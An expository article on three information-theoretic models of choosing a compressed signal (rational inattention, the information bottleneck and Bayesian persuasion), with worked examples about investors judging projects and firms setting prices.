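# Rational inattention, the information bottleneck and Bayesian persuasion: three models of choosing a compressed signal

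## Signals, posteriors and bits

Rational inattention, the information bottleneck and Bayesian persuasion are mathematical models of choosing how to summarise an unknown fact when passing on everything about it is impossible or unwise. The economist Christopher Sims set out rational inattention in 2003 as a model of people who could look up almost anything but have limited attention. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek wrote *The Information Bottleneck Method* with problems like speech in mind, where a transcript keeps the words and drops nearly all of the sound wave. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked how a prosecutor should design an investigation when the judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction.

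The first two models borrow their measure of information from communication engineering, and later work on persuasion does the same. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) defined the engineer's problem as reproducing at one place, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another, and treated the message's meaning as irrelevant to that problem. The three models also specify what a signal is for. It should help someone decide well in rational inattention, predict another variable in the information bottleneck, and get another person to act in a certain way in Bayesian persuasion. Comparing the models requires a little probability, one geometrical picture and a unit of information.

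### The project example

*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) contains an example small enough to work through by hand. A firm has many projects and wants investors to fund them. Each project is good or bad with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The investors get +1 for funding a good project, −7 for funding a bad one, and 0 for rejecting a project.

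Suppose the investors believe that a project is good with probability q. Approval is then worth q − 7(1 − q) = 8q − 7 to them, which is positive only if q is above 7/8. At the starting belief of 1/2, approval would lose them 3 on average, so without further information they reject every project. The firm wants as many approvals as it can get, whether the projects are good or bad. Because time is short, it can send only half as many yes-or-no messages as there are projects, or half a bit per project.

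### How a signal splits a belief

Call the unknown fact the state, x (here, whether the project is good), and call what somebody actually observes or receives the signal, t. A signal is fully described by a table of probabilities p(t|x), one row for each state. Here is a test that gets a project right 89% of the time:

| State | Test reads "good" | Test reads "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Project is good | 0.89 | 0.11 |
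| Project is bad | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The belief before the signal is the prior, p(x), and the belief after it is the posterior, p(x|t). Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

p(x|t) = p(x) p(t|x) / p(t), where p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x).

With a prior of 1/2, the test reads "good" half the time and raises the belief to 0.89. The other half of the time, it lowers the belief to 0.11. These average to 1/2, the prior. The average posterior always equals the prior, because when each posterior is multiplied by the probability of its signal and the results are added, the p(t) terms cancel and leave p(x). So a person who expects a report to make them more optimistic on average should already be more optimistic.

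Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility and show that it is the only restriction, so a signal exists for every set of posteriors and weights that average to the prior. Bayes' rule gives that signal as p(t|x) = p(t) p(x|t) / p(x). For example, the posteriors 1 and 1/3, with weights 1/4 and 3/4, average to a prior of 1/2. The formula then gives a certificate that half of the good projects and none of the bad ones receive. Choosing a signal is therefore equivalent to choosing how to split the prior, and the split is usually easier to think about.

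### The concave envelope

Splits are easier to think about because they can be drawn. In the graph, the horizontal axis is the belief q that a project is good, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the investors' payoff when they act optimally at that belief. The payoff is 0 up to q = 7/8, then rises linearly to 1 at q = 1. Uninformed investors stay at the prior of 1/2, so they earn 0.

A signal that splits the prior into two posteriors can be drawn as a straight line joining the points on the graph above those posteriors. The signal's average payoff is the height of the line at the prior, because the weights that average the two beliefs also average the two payoffs. The certificate's line joins (1/3, 0) to (1, 1) and has a height of 1/4 at the prior of 1/2. The 89% test's line joins (0.11, 0) to (0.89, 0.12) and has a height of only 0.06 there, because a belief of 0.89 is barely above the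 threshold. The highest line joins (0, 0) to (1, 1). It corresponds to learning the truth and earns the investors 1/2 per project.

Doing this for every possible prior gives a new curve called the concave envelope, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the graph. A string pulled tight over the top of the graph would take this shape. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the envelope's height at the prior is the highest average payoff that any signal can achieve. A signal therefore helps only at priors where the envelope is above the graph. If the payoff is concave in the belief, no signal does better than sending none. If it is convex, full disclosure is best.

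People who gather information for their own use are always in the convex case. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in the belief, and they choose the action whose line is highest, so the graph can only bend upwards. Free information never hurts them, and a signal that reveals the truth is best. Their choice of signal becomes interesting only when information has a cost or a limit. In persuasion, the person choosing the signal and the person acting on it want different things, so the graph may have jumps and bends in either direction.

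### Entropy and mutual information

Limiting information requires a way of measuring it. Shannon's measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats when they are natural, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Shannon credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If a state has two possible values and one has probability q, its entropy is written h(q). This function peaks at q = 1/2 and is very steep near 0 and 1, so even a small doubt adds a good deal of entropy. For example, an 11% chance of being wrong leaves about half the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, since h(0.11) is about 0.5 bits.

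Mutual information is the average fall in entropy from seeing the signal:

I(X;T) = H(X) − Σₜ p(t) H(X|T = t).

For the 89% test, the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.5 whatever the result, so the test carries about half a bit. *Information measures* (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2016) derives the general result that a symmetric signal about two equally likely states carries 1 − h(δ) bits if it is wrong with probability δ.

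In Shannon's theory, signals never increase uncertainty on average, but a particular signal can leave somebody less certain than before. The same notes give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins and asking whether at least one came up heads. The probability is 3/4 and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. Seeing that the second coin landed tails raises the entropy to one bit, because the answer now depends entirely on the first coin. Seeing heads reduces it to zero, because the answer is then certain. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the remaining entropy averages half a bit, which is less than the original 0.81.

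There is a second way to write mutual information, and it is the one behind most of the formulas in the information bottleneck. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It behaves somewhat like a distance, though D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. Mutual information is the average divergence of the posterior from the prior, Σₜ p(t) D(p(x|t)‖p(x)), so it measures how far the signal moves beliefs on average. For the 89% test, each reading gives a divergence of 0.89 log₂(0.89/0.5) + 0.11 log₂(0.11/0.5), or 0.74 − 0.24, which is 0.50 again. Mutual information is also the divergence between the joint distribution of X and T and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This form treats X and T symmetrically, so I(X;T) = I(T;X).

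### Garbling, and why more bits can be worth less

A garbling is a signal made from another signal by adding noise, without looking at the state again. If a clerk miscopies one in ten of the readings of the 89% test, the copy is right 81% of the time and carries about 0.30 bits, where the original carried 0.50. A garbling T′ of T never carries more information about X than T does. This is the data-processing inequality, and it follows from writing the information in the pair (T, T′) about X in two ways. That information equals I(X;T), because T′ adds nothing once T is known. It also equals I(X;T′) plus whatever T adds once T′ is known, which cannot be negative. So I(X;T′) ≤ I(X;T).

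A garbling T′ is also never more useful than the original signal T, since anyone who has T could add the noise themselves and then act as the holder of T′ would. David Blackwell proved the converse, which is much harder. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) states the theorem as an equivalence: one signal is at least as good as another for every payoff and every prior if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

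Most pairs of signals are not related in that way, though, and for those pairs the number of bits is a poor guide to value. In the project example, the certificate and the 89% test are such a pair. The certificate carries 0.31 bits and earns the investors 0.25 per project, while the test carries 0.50 bits and earns them 0.06. The investors lose so much on a bad project that they need near-certainty before approving, and the certificate provides it. If a bad project returned −1 instead of −7, the test would earn more than the certificate, 0.39 compared with an unchanged 0.25.

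Rauh and colleagues give an odder example. The state takes three values, and in one of them the payoff is zero whatever the decision maker does. One signal carries about 0.66 bits and yields an average payoff of 3/8, while a second carries 0.31 bits and yields 1/2. Much of the first signal's information is about whether the state is the one in which the action makes no difference. The second signal is the first applied to a blurred input, with two of the three states merged before anyone observes anything. By Blackwell's theorem, adding noise after the observation can never help, but adding it beforehand sometimes does because it changes which states the signal distinguishes well.

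Mutual information therefore measures how much a signal conveys, but not how valuable that information is. The models differ largely in what they use to determine this value.

### The rate-distortion function

Shannon accounted for a signal's value with a distortion d(x,t), a number for how bad it is to receive t when the state is x. The rate-distortion problem is to choose the probabilities p(t|x) that minimise I(X;T) while keeping the expected distortion at or below D. The minimum, as a function of D, is the rate-distortion function R(D).

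Tishby and colleagues go through the standard solution. The best signal has the form

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−s d(x,t)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes each row of the table add up to 1 and s is the steepness of the curve R(D) at the chosen D. A state leads to a given signal more often if the signal is common anyway and if it distorts that state little. When s is small the signal hardly responds to the state, and when s is large it almost always picks a signal with little distortion.

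For the projects, let t be a guess at the quality, and let the distortion be 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The solution is then a symmetric test, and R(D) = 1 − h(D) for any error rate up to one half. The lowest error rate possible with half a bit is 11%, which the 89% test achieves, although the investors would do better with a certificate. At that point s is about 2.1 nats, so tolerating one more percentage point of errors reduces the information needed by roughly 0.03 bits.

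A single yes-or-no message takes up a whole binary digit, but Shannon's coding theorem gives half a bit a practical meaning when long runs of states are encoded together. In the version for economists in Dean (2022), *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, someone observes n repetitions of the state and may send nR binary digits about them. If R is above R(D), then for large enough n some code keeps the average distortion as close to D as desired. If R is below R(D), no code does.

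The gain from handling states together is considerable. With half as many messages as projects, the obvious method is to report every second project truthfully and guess at the rest, which gets a quarter of all projects wrong. A code that describes a long list of projects jointly brings the errors down to nearly 11% with the same number of messages. (Whether human attention works anything like such a code is disputed.)

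### One table, three objectives

All three models are problems of choosing the table p(t|x). Rational inattention replaces distortion with the chooser's own payoff and maximises its expected value, either under an information budget (a cap on I(X;T)) or after subtracting an information price of λ per nat. The information bottleneck has no payoff. It adds a second variable, the relevance variable Y, and minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), where the trade-off parameter β sets how much compression to give up for more information about Y. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender chooses the table to maximise the sender's own payoff, but a receiver, who knows how the sender designed the signal, chooses the action. The basic version puts no limit on bits, so only Bayes' rule and the receiver's self-interest constrain the sender. Le Treust and Tomala add an information budget.

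## Rational inattention: choosing a signal for one's own decision

Sims wanted to explain why prices and spending react so slowly to news that anyone could look up. In most earlier models of people acting on noisy information, the modeller specified the noise, but Sims let people choose it themselves. In their survey *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) treat this freedom as the theory's distinctive feature. People may choose a signal of any form, and the model penalizes only the amount of information in it.

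### The static problem

In the one-off version, a person has a prior p(x) over the state and a list of possible actions, and action a pays u(a,x) in state x. They choose a signal, see how it comes out and take the action that looks best. They want the signal that maximises

E[u(a,x)] − λ I(X;T),

where λ is the information price. Sims's 2003 paper used an information budget instead, and in that version λ is the extra payoff that one more nat of budget would bring. For a given decision the solution has the same form either way.

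A signal never needs more than one value per action. Suppose the investors in the project example inspect every second project thoroughly and ignore the others, which uses half a bit per project. They approve the good projects among those they inspect, a quarter of the total, and earn 0.25 per project. Their signal has three values ("good", "bad" and "not inspected"), and two of these lead to rejection. If they merge those two, they are back to the certificate for half of the good projects, which earns the same 0.25 with only 0.31 bits. The other 0.19 bits distinguished the rejected projects known to be bad from those not inspected, which didn't affect any decision.

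Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), prove the general result in the same way. If an action is best after each of two signals, it is still best for someone who knows only that one of the two occurred, so merging them leaves the payoff unchanged. Merging is also a garbling, and it strictly reduces the information if the two posteriors differed. Each signal can therefore take the name of the action it leads to, and the problem becomes one of choosing p(a|x), the probability of each action in each state, to maximise

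Σₓ p(x) Σₐ p(a|x) u(a,x) − λ I(X;A).

### The modified logit formula

The solution comes from asking what happens when the person shifts a little probability towards action a in state x. Let p(a) = Σₓ p(x) p(a|x) be the overall frequency of the action. The mutual information is then

I(X;A) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ p(a|x) log [p(a|x)/p(a)].

Per unit of p(x), the shift changes the expected payoff at the rate u(a,x). It changes the information at the rate log [p(a|x)/p(a)]. (Differentiating p(a|x) log p(a|x) also gives a +1, but the effect on p(a) gives a −1, and the two cancel.) The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the person can only move probability from one action to another. At the best choice no such move helps, which means that u(a,x) − λ log [p(a|x)/p(a)] has the same value for every action in use. Rearranging gives Matějka and McKay's formula:

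p(a|x) = p(a) exp(u(a,x)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_b p(b) exp(u(b,x)/λ).

This is Shannon's rate-distortion solution with the payoff in place of minus the distortion and 1/λ in place of the steepness s.

Economists recognised the formula as a relative of the multinomial logit model, their standard tool for describing how people choose between products, candidates or ways of getting to work. In ordinary logit, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(u/λ). One established justification assumes that people evaluate each option with random errors drawn from an extreme value distribution, though nobody had a good psychological reason to expect that distribution. Another starts from R. Duncan Luce's axiom that the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available. Matějka and McKay supply a third justification, since the formula reduces to ordinary logit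 when the options are interchangeable under the prior and every p(a) is therefore equal.

When the actions are not interchangeable, p(a) makes the agent more likely to choose those that looked good before the signal arrived. This is equivalent to adding λ log p(a) to the payoff of action a in every state. When λ is larger, so that information is penalised more heavily, the choice depends less on the payoffs and more on p(a).

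### Which actions get used

The formula does not finish the job, because p(a) appears on both sides. Averaging p(a|x) over the states has to give back p(a). Dividing that requirement by p(a) gives

Σₓ p(x) exp(u(a,x)/λ) / Z(x) = 1 for every action in use.

By Bayes' rule, the terms of this sum are the posterior probabilities p(x|a), so the condition simply requires them to add up to 1.

For an action that the person never takes, the same sum must be at most 1. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, established that the equalities and inequalities together are necessary and sufficient for an optimum. The reason is easiest to see after putting the logit formula back into the objective, which then shrinks to

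λ Σₓ p(x) log Z(x).

Only the frequencies p(a) are left to choose. Moving a little probability to an unused action changes this quantity at the rate λ(S − 1), where S is the action's sum. If S were above 1, the person would gain by using the action occasionally.

The conditions are sufficient because the problem is convex, so any local maximum is global. Z(x) is linear in the frequencies and the logarithm is concave, so the reduced objective is concave. The original objective is also concave, because the expected payoff is linear in the table p(a|x) and mutual information is convex in it. Mutual information is convex because, if a coin toss decides which of two tables to use, someone who remembers the toss receives the average of the two amounts of information. Forgetting the toss is a garbling, so the mixed table carries no more than that average.

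Convexity depends on describing the choice by its table or by the frequencies of the actions. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, warn that when someone chooses the posteriors and their weights directly, the usual first-order conditions can hold at a point that is not the best one. They use the concave envelope to avoid this problem.

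### Computing the answer

There is usually no closed formula for the frequencies, but a short iteration finds them. It is called the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, after the information theorists Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto:

1. Start with any frequencies p(a) that are all positive.
2. Compute Z(x) for each state.
3. Multiply each p(a) by its sum, Σₓ p(x) exp(u(a,x)/λ) / Z(x), and go back to step 2.

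The new frequencies always add to 1. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, notes that the reduced objective rises with each round and converges to its maximum. If an action's sum stays below 1, its frequency falls toward zero. The starting frequencies must be positive because a frequency that starts at zero stays at zero when multiplied.

The calculation for the investors at λ = 0.675 starts from a guess that they approve half of all projects. Approving a good project gives exp(1/0.675) = 4.40, approving a bad one gives exp(−7/0.675) = 0.00003, and rejecting either gives exp(0) = 1. Z is therefore 2.70 for good projects and 0.50 for bad ones. The sum for approval is 0.5 × 4.40/2.70 plus a negligible term, or 0.815. Multiplying the approval rate by this sum lowers it from 0.500 to 0.407. Further rounds give 0.376, 0.363, 0.357 and 0.355, and the rate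 settles at 0.353.

### The investors' own half bit

With two states and two actions, the answer can also be worked out by hand. Z(x) is the same for every action, so Bayes' rule makes the ratio p(x|a)/exp(u(a,x)/λ) equal across all the actions in use. Caplin and Dean call this the invariant likelihood ratio property. Let q₁ be the belief that a project is good when the investors approve it, and q₀ the belief when they reject it. The property then gives one equation for each state:

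q₁ = q₀ exp(1/λ) and 1 − q₁ = (1 − q₀) exp(−7/λ).

Adding them and solving for q₀ gives

q₀ = (1 − exp(−7/λ)) / (exp(1/λ) − exp(−7/λ)).

At λ = 0.675 this is 0.99997/4.39943, or 0.227, and q₁ is 0.99998. The two beliefs must average to the prior of 1/2, so the approval rate is (0.5 − 0.227)/(1.000 − 0.227), or 0.353. An approval leaves almost no uncertainty, and a rejection leaves h(0.227) = 0.773 bits. The signal therefore carries 1 − 0.647 × 0.773, or 0.50 bits, which is the investors' budget.

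The best use of half a bit is to approve about 35% of projects, funding 71% of the good ones and fewer than one in 50,000 of the bad ones. The investors then earn 0.353 per project. With the same number of bits, they earn 0.25 by inspecting every second project and only 0.06 by using the 89% test.

In the concave-envelope picture, the investors add λ times the entropy of each posterior to its payoff, which gives max(0, 8q − 7) + λh(q), with h in nats. At λ = 0.675 the highest line over the prior touches this curve at 0.227 and just short of 1. The same calculation at other prices gives:

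| Price λ per nat | Belief in "good" on approval | Belief in "good" on rejection | Share approved | Bits per project | Payoff per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 48% | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 0.675 | 1.000 | 0.227 | 35% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.368 | 21% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 0.997 | 0.488 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

As information gets dearer, the investors hardly become any more careless about what they approve. They approve less. Eventually they stop looking altogether, and the inequality for unused actions says when. If they always reject, Z(x) is 1 in both states, so approval stays unused as long as

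½ exp(1/λ) + ½ exp(−7/λ) ≤ 1.

This holds once λ is above about 1.45. Beyond that price they reject every project unseen.

A price on information lets people use more of it when more is at stake, which a fixed budget rules out. If every payoff doubles, investors who pay 0.675 per nat behave as if the price had halved, using 0.85 bits per project and approving 47% of projects. Investors with a fixed budget of half a bit still approve 35%, and the only change is that an extra nat would be worth twice as much to them.

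At a fixed price, the equations for q₀ and q₁ do not contain the prior. If 60% of projects were good, the investors would still reach one of the same two beliefs, but they would reach the higher one more often and approve 48% of projects. They would stop looking if fewer than 22.7% of projects were good. Caplin and Dean show more generally that the optimal posteriors are the same for every prior that is a weighted average of them.

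All this assumes that the investors can get exactly the signal they want, one that misses 29% of good projects and passes almost no bad ones. Maćkowiak and colleagues give Sims's counterexample of an oil prospector, who can only find out by drilling a test well. His expense is the drilling, and no cleverly designed question can replace it. They expect the theory to work best where information is plentiful and decisions repeat, as for a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs and has learned where to look. They expect it to work less well for a driver when the car in front spins out of control. Repetition is also their answer to the objection that people with limited attention could hardly solve such an optimisation problem, since people who face the same decision repeatedly need to find a good strategy only once, perhaps by trial and error. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the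 range of decisions the theory covers.

### Mistakes, biases and neglected options

People in this model make random mistakes, and the stakes determine which ones. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the case of an employer who must decide whether to hire an applicant of unknown quality x or settle for a fixed alternative worth R. If the prior is symmetric around R, the probability of hiring is

exp(x/λ) / (exp(x/λ) + exp(R/λ)).

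The employer rarely rejects an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one. Most errors involve applicants with x close to R, where a wrong decision reduces the employer's payoff only slightly.

If the employer expects applicants from some group to be better than R, the tilt p(a) also affects hiring. An applicant from that group is more likely to be hired at every level of true quality, because the employer has chosen to look for different evidence. The investors' tilt is against approval. With half a bit of information, they behave like ordinary logit choosers for whom approval pays about 0.41 less than it really does.

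If an action's frequency is zero, the person never considers it, whatever the state. The remaining actions form what economists call a consideration set. Many models assume that people look at a short list, whereas Caplin and colleagues derive the list from the cost of attention. In simple settings the list contains the options that are best on their own, but in richer ones whether an option belongs depends on what else is on the list. Caplin and Dean show that some optimal strategy uses no more actions than there are states, so the list can be very short. Even if the investors were offered a hundred levels of funding, they would have no reason to use more than two.

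An example from Matějka and McKay shows why options cannot be judged one at a time. A traveller can take a red bus, a blue bus or a train. Each bus is fast with probability 1/2, and a fast bus is worth 1 and a slow one 0. The train is always worth 1/2, so all three options look equally good in advance. If one bus is fast exactly when the other is slow, the traveller uses all their attention to find out which is fast and never takes the train. The inequality confirms this, because the train's sum is 1/cosh(1/(2λ)), which is below 1 for any positive λ.

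The decision-maker can end up never choosing the train even when it is sometimes the best option. At λ = 0.4, the condition excludes the train whenever the correlation between the buses' speeds is below about −0.31. At that correlation, both buses are slow 17% of the time, which makes the train the best choice, but the gain from identifying those cases is too small to justify acquiring the information.

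### Duplicates and added options

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to ordinary logit in 1960. Suppose someone takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Ordinary logit gives each option a probability of 1/3, so the probability of taking the train falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the traveller has gained only a choice of bus colour.

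Adding a second bus does not draw rationally inattentive travellers away from the train if they know beforehand that the two buses are equivalent. The buses then have the same payoff in every state, so only their combined frequency affects Z(x). The solution is therefore the same as for "bus or train", with a total of 1/2 for the buses. The model does not determine how that half divides between red and blue, so the optimal frequencies are not unique in this case.

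Part of Luce's axiom does survive. For a fixed prior, the logit formula gives

p(a|x)/p(b|x) = [p(a)/p(b)] exp((u(a,x) − u(b,x))/λ),

so the relative odds of two actions are the same in any two states that differ only in the payoff of a third. Matějka and McKay turn this into a pair of axioms that someone could check against data on choices without knowing the payoffs or the prior. Adding an option is another matter, because it changes the decision problem and with it the signal worth having.

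Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular. In another of their examples, a person chooses between a risky action that pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and a safe one that always pays 1/2. State 1 has probability 3/4, and the price of information is 0.5. The risky action's sum, relative to always playing safe, is ¾ exp(−1) + ¼ exp(1), or about 0.96. Because this is below 1, the person always plays safe and never investigates.

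With a third action that yields 3 in state 1 and −3 in state 2, knowing the state becomes valuable, and the person acquires a nearly perfect signal. They take the new action when the signal indicates state 1 and the risky action when it indicates state 2, since the risky action then yields 1 almost for certain. The risky action's frequency rises from zero to about 25%, and the person no longer takes the safe action. A model in which people maximise a randomly fluctuating utility cannot produce this rise, because in such a model a new option can only take choices away from existing ones. *Attentional Complements* draws the related conclusion that limited attention can make goods that are substitutes in people's preferences look like complements in the data, so an analyst who ignores attention will misread the preferences.

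In the model, improving an option never makes people choose it less often. This can fail when the signal is fixed in advance. Matějka and McKay describe two equally likely states in which action 1 pays −2 or 4 and action 2 pays 0 or −2. The only signal available is the payoff of action 2 plus a small random error. It reveals the state, and the person takes action 2 in the first state. If action 2's payoff in the second state rises to 0, the signal no longer distinguishes the states, so the person always takes action 1. People who choose their own signals would avoid this problem, because they could choose one that depends directly on the state.

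### Matching actions to states

Engh's comment reinterprets the same mathematics as entropic optimal transport, which also removes the restriction to a finite list of actions. Optimal transport is the problem of matching two distributions, such as factories and customers, as profitably as possible when the totals on both sides are fixed. The entropic version subtracts the mutual information between the two sides, which penalises precise matching. Mathematicians also call it the Schrödinger bridge problem, after Erwin Schrödinger's 1931 work.

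For the investors, the two sides are projects and decisions. If they had to approve exactly half of all projects, choosing which ones would be an entropic transport problem, in which they trade better matches against the cost of information. The only difference in rational inattention is that the investors also choose the approval rate. Engh therefore splits rational inattention into an inner problem of finding the best match for given action frequencies and an outer problem of finding the best frequencies.

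The solution to the inner problem has the form

p(a,x) = p(a) p(x) exp(u(a,x)/λ − α(a) − β(x)),

with one number α(a) for each action and one number β(x) for each state (this β has nothing to do with the information bottleneck's trade-off parameter). They are the multipliers that make the totals come out right. Up to a constant, α(a) is the gain, in units of λ, from moving a little more probability to action a. If the investors are free to set the frequencies, α(a) must be zero for every action they use and no higher than zero for the rest. This is Caplin, Dean and Leahy's condition again, now with a plain economic meaning.

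It also explains the multiplication in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Each round computes a provisional α(a) and multiplies the action's frequency by exp(α(a)). In the first round for the investors, the provisional value for approval was log 0.815, or −0.20. The negative value indicated that approving half of all projects was too much.

Engh uses results from the theory of transport to prove the logit formula and the optimality conditions for essentially arbitrary sets of actions, including continuous ones such as a price or a quantity. An optimum exists if, for instance, the set is compact (for real numbers, closed and bounded) and the payoff never jumps downwards in the limit. Engh concludes that economists can legitimately replace a continuous choice with a fine grid of actions.

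## Attention to continuous and changing quantities

Sims developed rational inattention while studying prices and spending, where the choice is a number and the best number keeps changing. He first made the argument in *Stickiness* (1998). Economic quantities respond slowly and smoothly to changes elsewhere in the economy, but they also move erratically on their own. Economists had explained the slow response by the costs of changing a price, delays in the arrival of news and similar mechanisms. In *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda*, Sims (2006) objects that these explanations match both the slow responses and the erratic movements only if the modeller adds elaborate forms of inertia that are hard to observe.

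Matějka and Sims (2011) point out in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems* that anyone with an internet connection could look up interest rates every day and adjust their bank balance accordingly, but hardly anyone does. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) showed that a limit on Shannon information can play much the same role as an adjustment cost, even when there is no such cost.

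### Estimating one number

Suppose the investors now price each project instead of approving or rejecting it. A project's value x, measured from the mean, is normally distributed with variance s², and the investors lose the squared difference between their price and the value. With no information, they set the price at the mean and lose s² on average. Learning the value exactly would take infinitely many bits, because a real number has infinitely many digits, so any finite number of bits leaves some error.

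Call the remaining expected squared error v. Among all distributions with variance v, the normal has the highest entropy, ½ log(2πev) nats. A signal that leaves an error of v therefore leaves at most that much entropy, and it must carry at least

I = ½ log(s²/v)

nats. The value plus an independent, normally distributed error achieves this minimum, so no other kind of signal does better. The investors then choose v to minimise v + (λ/2) log(s²/v). The slope of this expression is 1 − λ/(2v), which gives

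v = min(s², λ/2).

The investors learn only if the variance is above λ/2, and they stop when it falls to λ/2, however uncertain they were to begin with. Under a budget of B bits, the remaining variance is s² × 2^(−2B), so each half bit halves it.

With half a bit of information, the error in the best signal has the same variance as the value, and the investors set each price half as far from the average as the value they observe. A project worth 10 more than average gets a price 5 above average, plus a random error. Sims wanted both the muted response and the noise, and here the limit on information causes both.

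### Dividing attention

When the investors estimate several independent quantities, with a separate squared loss for each, the penalty per nat is the same for every quantity. The remaining variance of each is therefore again the smaller of its own variance and λ/2. If the investors have a fixed information budget instead, λ takes the value at which the information they use on all the quantities adds up to that budget. Engineers call this solution reverse water-filling. Each variance can be pictured as a column of that height, standing in a tank filled with water to λ/2. The investors remove the variance above the water and leave the rest, so they ignore any quantity whose column is completely submerged.

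For example, suppose three quantities have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25. The first bit goes entirely to the first quantity and reduces its variance from 4 to 1. The next two bits are split equally between the first two quantities and reduce both variances to 0.25. The third quantity gets attention only after these three bits.

This assumes that each quantity has its own estimate. If one price depends on the sum of two costs, the best signal is about the sum, not each cost separately. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a seller of two products who gains from lowering one price when the other rises. The difference between the two demand conditions then matters more than their total, and if information is costly enough, the seller studies only the difference.

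### Tracking a moving target

Suppose next that the state changes every period according to x′ = ρx + e, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and e is a fresh normal shock with variance σ². The decision maker has B bits per period. If the error variance after one period's signal is v, it grows to ρ²v + σ² before the next signal, which then divides it by 2^(2B). In the steady state these two effects balance:

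v = (ρ²v + σ²) / 2^(2B), so v = σ² / (2^(2B) − ρ²).

A persistent quantity is much easier to follow than one drawn independently each period, because old information stays useful. Half a bit of information per period leaves about 9% of the state's long-run variance unresolved at ρ = 0.95, compared with 50% at ρ = 0.

The best estimate combines the previous estimate, carried forward, with the new signal. The new signal gets a weight of 1 − 2^(−2B), which is one half for half a bit. If a shock of size 1 arrives in period 0, the state is ρᵏ after k periods, and the average response of the estimate is

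ρᵏ (1 − 2^(−2B(k+1))).

The term in brackets is the fraction of the shock that the decision maker has noticed so far. At ρ = 0.95 and half a bit per period, the numbers are:

| Periods since the shock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Average estimate | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The state's response peaks immediately, and the estimate's response peaks three periods later. At this persistence, the estimate's peak is delayed whenever the budget is below about 2.1 bits per period, and immediate when the budget is larger. If many people track the same state and make independent errors, the errors cancel in the average, so the economy as a whole moves smoothly even though each person's behaviour is noisy.

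### Why prices respond slowly to monetary news

The best-known application is *Optimal Sticky Prices Under Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2009). Earlier models of imperfect information could explain why prices adjust slowly only by assuming that firms could not observe monetary policy, which central banks announce publicly. In this model, all information is available to every firm, and firms can change their prices every quarter at no cost, but each firm can process only a limited amount of information. A firm's best price depends on conditions in the whole economy and on its own costs and demand, and it must learn about the economy separately from its own conditions.

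If the shocks were independent from quarter to quarter, the firm would face a water-filling problem with two columns. The ratio r is the variance in the best price due to the economy divided by the variance due to the firm's own conditions. With B bits in total, the firm allocates B/2 + ¼ log₂ r bits to the economy, or none if r is below 2^(−2B).

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt estimate the economy-wide shocks from US national income between 1959 and 2004. They choose the firm-specific shocks so that prices change by 9.7% on average, as they do in US consumer price data excluding sales. The standard deviation of firm-specific conditions is then 11.8 times that of total spending. With a budget of 3 bits a quarter, firms give 96% of their attention (2.88 bits) to their own conditions and 4% (0.12 bits) to the economy. As a rough guide from the tracking formula, a firm makes about 15% of the required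 adjustment in the first quarter with 0.12 bits and 98% with 2.88 bits.

Prices therefore move often and by large amounts, yet the overall price level reacts weakly and late to a change in total spending. Until it adjusts, the change affects how much people buy and produce. This effect is stronger because a firm's best price also depends on what other firms charge. When others react slowly, a firm has less to react to and less reason to pay attention to the economy. If all other firms set perfect prices, each firm would pay about three times as much attention to it.

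The model also predicts that in a less stable economy, firms would pay more attention to total spending, but not enough to make up for the larger shocks, so output would also become more volatile. In a model of adjustment costs, the form of the stickiness need not change with the economy in this way.

The budget of 3 bits is the weakest part of the calibration. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt have no independent evidence for it and chose it so that firms would set nearly optimal prices. Firms in the model track their best price closely, leaving about 1/300 of the original variance, so it is at least plausible that they wouldn't bother to track it more closely. The model also can't explain why actual prices stay fixed for months, since its firms change theirs every quarter.

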